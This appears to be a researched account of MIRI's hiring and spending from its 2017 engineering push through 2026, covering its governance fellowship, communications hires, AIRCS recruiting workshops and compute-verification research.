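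*Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (Brewer and Barnett, December 2025) gives the clearest picture of this work. Fellows would choose a project in the first week of the eight-week program and spend the other seven working on it full-time. One suggested project was to find out which signals from a chip best distinguish AI training from other heavy computing when the operator is trying to hide the training. Another was to check the common assumption that existing chips are too insecure for remote verification. If cameras and similar measures could make up for these chips' weaknesses, an agreement would not have to wait years for new ones.

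A third project concerned "fixed sets", a way to limit the size of AI clusters by restricting communication between groups of chips. To train a large model, many chips must keep exchanging updates to the model's internal numbers. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a small group of chips but only a very slow connection to the outside. If a model has a trillion numbers and each update takes two bytes per number, one full round of updates is two terabytes, which needs about 33 minutes to leave the group at one gigabyte per second. At that rate, 100,000 rounds would take more than six years. A written answer is only a few kilobytes, so the chips could still run existing models for the public. But developers can compress updates or exchange them less often, so the fellow would have to work out the method's security assumptions and how robust it would be.

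Other projects needed a lawyer or a historian more than an engineer. Fellows could analyse the US president's legal powers to halt AI development, or look through past arms control treaties for steps that helped countries that distrusted each other cooperate. Brewer and Barnett wanted people who cared deeply about existential risk, had experience in research or policy, and could work alone for long stretches.

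Like the workshops of 2013 and the internships of 2017, the fellowship was also a way to recruit, and finding full-time staff was one of its main goals. MIRI aimed for 5 to 20 fellows, depending on how strong the applicants were, and was willing to split them into smaller groups to suit their schedules. It paid $1,200 a week, or about $5,200 a month, plus flights and housing for an opening week in Berkeley. That is less than MIRI spent on each intern in 2018, but fellows could work from home after the opening week. MIRI could not sponsor visas, which ruled out some people whom remote work might have attracted.

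### Two to eight communicators

On December 10, 2025, six days before the fellowship announcement, MIRI published *MIRI Comms is hiring*. It hoped to add between two and eight people to its communications team within three months because of the success of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares published that September. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that the book was an instant bestseller and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026.

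In 2025 the communications team had organised its work around the launch and had let other things slide. For 2026 MIRI wanted "ambitious experimentation" with new ways to reach people, and it listed seven roles that it expected to overlap:

- A core communications manager would look after the website, blog, inboxes and existing social media accounts.
- A social media manager would make MIRI's use of social media more deliberate. MIRI called its existing efforts haphazard and halfhearted.
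- A media outreach director would build a network of journalists, influencers and other people with audiences of their own.
- An analyst would track what was working and which ideas confused people.
- A pipeline builder would develop reliable ways to get MIRI's ideas to new audiences.
- A staff writer would write, and a managing editor would run the editorial side.

Only the last two roles are mainly about producing text. This fits Duleba's 2024 plan for MIRI to build durable material first. With the book and a new website finished, MIRI needed people to bring readers to them. The plan had advanced slowly, since Duleba was already considering two of the roles, a social media specialist and a managing editor, nineteen months earlier.

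MIRI described an imaginary team meeting to show what the work would be like. One person reports on a collaboration with a well-known YouTuber and a pitch to Netflix. Another has tested half a dozen metaphors for a point that people often misunderstand, and a writer has cut a governance paper to two-thirds of its length. MIRI wanted self-directed people who each had one or two specialities. It planned to hire between two and eight people, a wide range which suggests that the number of hires and their roles would depend on the quality of the candidates.

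Most salaries would be between $80,000 and $160,000. A "stellar" candidate could earn much more, and MIRI invited any national media figure worth $500,000 a year to get in touch. The invitation may have been another attempt to find the spokesperson MIRI had wanted since 2024. MIRI asked its existing network first and planned a broader search on LinkedIn and similar sites in January. Starting with its network made it easier to find people who already shared its outlook, but probably not people with mass media experience. MIRI later closed applications, according to a note on its LessWrong copy of the post.

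Staff could work remotely, in Berkeley, or both. In 2018, MIRI had told applicants that its work was not outreach and that its most exciting projects required living in Berkeley. Those statements made sense for a small group doing private research, but they don't suit a team whose job is to reach as many people as possible. Job boards don't reliably reflect this change. In January 2026, one copied MIRI's fuller description of the communications jobs but labelled them as on-site in Berkeley, so the office requirement listed for governance researchers may also be unreliable.

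In that fuller description, MIRI divided its efforts largely between technical governance and communications and did not mention alignment research. MIRI had stopped advertising for that kind of work but kept some of the people who had done it. Longterm Wiki's *Team*, which preserves a copy of MIRI's staff page from March 2026, still lists Benya Fallenstein, hired as a mathematician in 2014, and another researcher, Sam Eisenstat, under the title "Research".

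The communications team soon produced some of the promised experiments. In March, MIRI (2026) urged supporters to buy tickets for *The AI Doc*, a documentary made by others that it considered as valuable as its own book. By June the team was publishing news and commentary seven days a week on AI StopWatch, a channel introduced in MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). The team also covers jobs, robots and privacy there, hoping that people who come for those subjects will become more interested in the risk of extinction. The channel is a clear example of wave content, and would have been hard for the two-person team that MIRI had at the start of 2024.

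### An adviser in Washington

In August 2026 MIRI advertised for a policy adviser, preferably based in Washington, at a salary of $100,000 to $300,000. The adviser would brief government offices, comment on draft legislation, and develop MIRI's ideas into bills. MIRI especially wanted people with a strong background in government or a record of getting policies changed. It did not require a degree or much previous involvement in AI safety, but applicants had to know its views from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* well enough to decide whether they wanted to "push hard for the team".

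This was a considerably looser standard than the one Duleba had set for the first communications hires. The adviser job was also the first of these to consist mainly of dealing with governments, three years after MIRI had made policy its priority. MIRI also changed its standard paragraph about the governance team. In the 2025 manager post, it wanted a team that could "quickly produce a large range of research outputs", but now it wanted one that could "lead to implementation of our governance research". MIRI may have only adapted the sentence to suit an adviser, but the duties also shifted from producing research towards getting it implemented.

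MIRI's page on the job board startup.jobs, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, showed two open positions at the end of August. In early November, none of the six latest posts on MIRI's blog was devoted to hiring. Anyone who followed only the blog would have missed the adviser job, although its listing reveals more about MIRI's policy work than any earlier notice.

### Researchers as advocates

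One objection to the new strategy is that MIRI had spent years selecting people for mathematical ability and interest in alignment, and such people may not be good at persuading legislators or the public.

The objection is weaker than it appears for public communication. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote MIRI's most successful public work, both belonged to the old research staff, and their years of arguing about the subject probably helped. Verification research also suits people used to looking for the one case in which a safeguard fails. The objection is stronger for government work, because knowing mathematics does not teach anyone how a congressional office handles a draft bill. MIRI's search for a policy adviser addresses that gap.

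Hiring new writers also led to disagreement within MIRI about its audiences, and by spring 2024 Duleba had concluded that this was a major obstacle to finishing anything. Howe said that senior staff knew the many ways clever people misunderstood MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences, and that each side often doubted the other's approach would work. A retreat settled some of the differences, and the team turned to message testing and interviews to settle others. The analyst MIRI sought in 2025 would have continued the testing and interviews. The new website missed its planned 2024 launch, partly because the team found the text hard to write.

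Recruitment did not change who made the main decisions. All five leaders listed on the March 2026 staff page had worked at MIRI since well before 2023. They could take advice from people with media or government experience, but they could also overrule that advice, even if their own view of the public or Congress was wrong.

MIRI has also used outside specialists. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence with the agency Don't Panic. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) welcomed the investment but doubted that the campaign's video would convince anyone new to the subject, because it never defined superintelligence or explained why it might cause extinction. Its emotional appeal, in rcc's view, could persuade viewers only that extinction was bad. Another reader, Caleb Biddulph, thought the video seemed fine, because plenty of people already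 distrusted AI companies.

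## Recruiting events, hires and spending compared with the plans

### Getting to know candidates first

In the mid-2010s, MIRI hired researchers only after they had been involved with it less formally. Candidates usually began by working on one of its published problems, sometimes in a local study group, where MIRI paid for snacks and other expenses. They then attended a research workshop in the Bay Area, and those who did well might work part-time as contractors before MIRI offered them a full-time job.

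MIRI's hiring process was slow, but MIRI was not in a hurry. In a summer 2015 advertisement for an office manager, Alex Vermeer wrote that MIRI had one full-time researcher in 2013 and would probably have about six by the end of 2015. After its research team doubled, MIRI stopped actively looking for researchers for six months. Before it changed strategy in 2017, it planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 research staff and then stay at that size.

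In December 2017 MIRI dropped that limit and sought about ten new research staff within two years, mostly software engineers. In 2018 it tried several ways to find them. The most popular was a summer fellows programme of two and a half weeks, run with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. According to MIRI, the programme received over 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 in 2017. However, it was aimed more at mathematicians than at engineers, and the 2018 programme was more mathematical than the one before. MIRI's supply of applicants therefore grew fastest in mathematics, where it was hiring slowly.

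MIRI had nine research interns in 2018. Six of them came for ten weeks in the summer and worked largely on tiling agents, the problem of how an agent can trust its successor. By the following spring, MIRI had made formal offers to two of the nine. It also used a $150,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to offer technically skilled people three to six months of support while they retrained for alignment work. It made two of these grants in 2018, totaling $54,000. One recipient, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, which helped the field but did not add to MIRI's staff.

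MIRI recruited engineers mainly through AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of free workshops it ran with CFAR. Each lasted four or five days and was held in a former bed-and-breakfast on the Californian coast. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* explains that participants came largely from communities whose ways of thinking seemed to suit the problem, such as functional programmers. They attended classes on reasoning and on AI risk, with long breaks for conversation.

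The eight AIRCS workshops in 2018 brought MIRI one full-time researcher and four interns, and MIRI thought about ten more participants had a good chance of joining within a year. Later workshops had about 15 participants each. If the 2018 workshops were at least as large, MIRI met about 120 people or more and made one immediate hire. The yield improved over time, and by December 2019 both MIRI's hires and its job trials typically came from these workshops (MIRI, 2019).

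### An applicant at a workshop

AIRCS workshops both taught participants and tested them, which could be uncomfortable for someone who needed a job. *AIRCS Workshop*, by a former postdoctoral researcher named Arthur, describes the process. Arthur applied after reading a February 2019 post in which Buck Shlegeris, MIRI's recruiter, encouraged software engineers to apply. He took a multiple-choice quiz, had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, and spent two days on a programming task. MIRI paid him more for two hours of work on the task than a French doctoral student earns in a day. It then flew him to California for an AIRCS workshop before deciding whether to offer him an internship.

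Arthur's main complaint was that he could not separate the workshop from the job interview. In exercises called circles, participants put their feelings into words in front of a group, which was awkward for him while MIRI was considering hiring him. Other exercises involved working on a personal problem, and one of his biggest was that he had no salary. The person teaching him how to solve it might also have a say in whether MIRI hired him. MIRI turned him down half a week after the workshop. He also left without learning what he could do to advance AI safety research, though he said he appreciated having gone. Another past participant reported similar confusion.

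In the comments on *AIRCS Workshop*, Shlegeris agreed that the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better, but he thought Arthur had misunderstood circling and several things that staff had said. Shlegeris considered Arthur a good programmer but had guessed beforehand that he knew too little about AI safety to join right away, and had invited him in case the guess was wrong. Arthur replied that he would have liked to know this in advance. Anna Salamon, replying for the organisers, said that AIRCS also prepared people for careers elsewhere and that the team kept making small adjustments in response to feedback.

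One account isn't enough to tell how common the problem was, and another commenter thought it had affected Arthur more than most. But Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop had decided the outcome, and that an engineer could do well on the programming task and still fail for lack of background in AI safety. MIRI made this requirement much clearer in its 2017 internship notice than in its 2018 call for engineers.

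### Ten hires in two years

MIRI kept returning to its target of about ten hires in later updates, beginning with the 2018 fundraiser post by MIRI (2018):

| Date | Gain in research staff since December 2017 | What MIRI then expected |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 2 | Ten was still "doable (though ambitious)" |
| May 2019 | 3 | Six to eight by the end of 2019, possibly nine or ten |
| December 2019 | 8 | A ninth in February 2020 |

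MIRI did not say whether it had subtracted departures, which matters because high turnover among researchers in 2017 had left it with fewer net additions than it had budgeted for. "Up eight" suggests a net figure, as does the size of the team. In 2017 MIRI expected its hiring plan to roughly double the research staff, so it must have had about ten or eleven researchers. The ninth addition would bring the team to 20, a net gain of nine or ten, so either MIRI had subtracted departures or there were hardly any to subtract.

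MIRI therefore came close to its target, although one of the eight was on a six-month trial. Some of the others worked partly or wholly outside the 2017 research directions that had prompted the expansion. Edward Kmett was developing programming languages. Evan Hubinger, a former intern, was studying how to keep unintended goals out of systems trained by "amplification", an alignment proposal from outside MIRI.

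In November 2018, Shlegeris wanted dozens of engineers but thought MIRI would more likely hire about ten over the next year. A year later he put the number at around five and admitted that he had been "off by a factor of two". He had decided that MIRI needed to be pickier, because small differences in competence made large differences in output. The work was abstract, and MIRI's Haskell code relied on unusual techniques that helped programmers who understood them but hindered others. MIRI also had few managers, so engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on. He had also come to prefer an internship or trial before a full-time offer, which delayed hiring.

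This explanation conflicts with part of MIRI's 2018 case for hiring engineers. Soares had argued then that new staff no longer needed to share the leaders' research taste so exactly, but Shlegeris found that they still had to understand the whole programme well enough to direct themselves. He thought MIRI might be able to hire a wider range of engineers if it had more managers, but the 2017 target covered only research staff.

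### What the expansion cost

MIRI's spending outran its plans by more than its hiring fell short of them:

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8 million (December 2017) | Just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million (December 2017), then $4.8 million (November 2018) | About $6 million |
| 2020 | $6.8 million (December 2019) | Slightly above $7.4 million expected in December 2020, later given as $7.7 million |

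In 2018 MIRI spent about $950,000 more than planned, although it gained only three researchers. Donors had given far more at the end of 2017 than MIRI expected, and it used much of the extra money to prepare for growth. It spent about $300,000 on securing, renovating and equipping a larger office in Berkeley, and also spent money on AIRCS, internships and raises.

MIRI originally forecast spending of $3.5 million for 2019, assuming that its hiring plan would succeed. It spent about 70 per cent more, for slightly fewer people than planned. Between 2017 and 2019 its spending almost tripled, from $2.1 million, while its research team did not quite double. The overspending in 2020 is weaker evidence about the cost of recruitment, because most of it came from relocating staff and taking precautions during the pandemic.

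### A nearly full team and a failed project

In December 2019 MIRI planned to keep growing at the same rate, with about ten more research staff by the end of 2021 and ten AIRCS workshops in 2020. Soares said that progress had been slower than expected and that he had hoped for more exciting results by then. But he felt less confused each week and expected such results reasonably soon.

A year later Soares had changed his mind. In MIRI's update (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them best. Others tried to rescue the project or turned to different experiments.

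The hiring push nearly succeeded, so a simple shortage of staff is a less likely explanation for the failure. It is still possible, because five of the eight people added joined after the May 2019 count and had at most about a year and a half on the work. But Soares had justified the expansion by saying that MIRI could turn more engineers' hours into progress. MIRI got many more hours, and its leaders still concluded that they were moving too slowly.

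The hiring target measured whether MIRI could find and pay suitable people, so it could not have revealed problems with the research itself. MIRI published no similar target for what those people should discover, and outsiders still have little information for judging their results. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked for the costs and working hours of the unpublished projects, even if MIRI had to leave out their content. A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the reason MIRI published no complete list of outputs and budgets.

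Careful selection of hires may also have made it harder for MIRI to change direction. Shlegeris advised people who wanted to work there to learn Haskell and dependent type theory, though MIRI sometimes hired people who knew no Haskell. These skills suited an attempt to build new foundations for AI, but were less useful once MIRI's leaders had given up on it.

The end of the hiring push was harder for outsiders to see. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*, Viktoriya describes applying from Russia for a software engineering job in February 2020. She took the same kind of quiz as Arthur and received a rejection with a list of tasks that might change Shlegeris's mind. She completed one, which took about a week. Two months later he told her that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that he would put her on a list of people to contact when it resumed, but MIRI never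 contacted her.

Viktoriya suspected that MIRI had stopped needing programmers by the end of February 2020 and was using the pandemic as an excuse. This is unlikely, since MIRI's plans of December 2019 still called for ten more researchers. More likely, the pandemic interrupted hiring and the change of strategy made the interruption permanent. A former employee attributed the silence to ordinary administrative lapses. MIRI had software for tracking tasks, but the former employee knew of no system for checking whether it had forgotten an applicant, and nobody treated updating its public pages as a priority. The AIRCS workshops also stopped in early 2020, and as of 2023 MIRI was not planning any more.

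### A quiet year of rebuilding

By the end of 2022 MIRI had 11 people on its payroll, according to the LessWrong user Roko (2024), and its annual spending had fallen to $5.4 million. In December 2024 Roko publicly asked what MIRI had been doing for the past twelve months. MIRI's website listed a workshop from 2018 and some papers from 2015, and the organization had assets of about $20 million.

Harlan Stewart answered for the communications team, listing the new governance team, a much smaller amount of alignment research, some work in Washington, and long-lasting communications projects that MIRI had not yet announced. He said 2024 had looked quiet from outside largely because of the effort of changing strategy.

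MIRI's accounts support him. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported that it had concentrated on hiring and training, and that a book and an introductory resource on AI risk were still in preparation. It expected to have spent $5.6 million in 2024, less than planned, and to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. Part of the answer was already on MIRI's website, in strategy posts from earlier that year announcing the new teams, but the introductory resource and the book, which appeared nine months after the update, were not yet available.

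The governance team probably fell short of the five to eight members MIRI had wanted by the end of 2024. A later version of MIRI's page for the team lists three researchers and a "Former Research Lead", Lisa Thiergart, who had founded the team in February 2024. One of the three researchers, Peter Barnett, was a transfer who had joined MIRI in 2022 to work on alignment.

### Results in 2026

Spending rose to about $7.1 million in 2025, slightly above the forecast of $6.5 million to $7 million. For 2026, MIRI (2025) projected about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, a category that covered most of the governance work. The total included $600,000 to $1 million in pay for new staff. MIRI did not know whether it would hire one or two communicators or many more, partly because it did not know how much donors would give. This helps explain why it advertised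 for two to eight.

MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted. MIRI would have had to spend much of 2026 raising money, but in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million shortly afterwards. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the donations together roughly tripled its reserves, which made it much more confident about hiring.

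According to MIRI, its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13 by March. The figure of 5 apparently leaves out Yudkowsky and Soares, since MIRI had counted about seven a few months earlier with them included. The net gain of eight in about three months was at the top of the advertised range, and hiring was much faster than in the 2017 push. At the middle of the advertised pay range, eight salaries alone would cost about $960,000 a year, nearly all that MIRI had set aside for new staff of every kind.

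The jobs did not exactly match the seven advertised roles. MIRI's 2026 staff list includes a core communications manager, as planned, but also three "communications generalists", a title MIRI had not advertised. Mitchell Howe, already on the team in 2024, became lead media analyst. MIRI had warned that the roles would overlap, and it seems to have fitted them to the people it found.

New members of the governance team soon produced much of its research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers for a July workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Robi Rahman or Naci Cankaya, neither of whom is on the earlier team page, is the sole or first-named author on four of them.

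One of Cankaya's papers won the workshop's best paper award. It is about how an inspector could check that a data centre is running only the AI models its owner has declared. The inspector can rerun some of the calculations, but chips round numbers, so small differences in how they do the calculations can slightly change the results. If the inspector has to accept an approximate match, the owner could hide information in the difference. Cankaya showed that most of this apparent randomness comes from how the hardware and software are set up. An inspector who knows the setup can reproduce the outputs exactly, even on different hardware.

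Rahman's results were less encouraging for a halt. He estimated that a developer with less than $4 billion of hardware could pass the highest threshold in current regulation by spreading training across many clusters, each too small for regulators to track. Governments would also need to track chips, protect whistleblowers and limit unregistered hardware.

The result of the governance fellowship is less clear. According to MIRI's *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI*, it ran in summer 2026, and MIRI does not plan another in the near future. MIRI may have found the people it needed, or the programme may have taken too much staff time for what it produced. MIRI published the reading lists and research advice it had prepared for the fellows, and noted that promising researchers had usually spent a lot of time learning about the field before joining such a programme. Shlegeris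 had similarly judged that Arthur programmed well enough but knew too little about AI safety.
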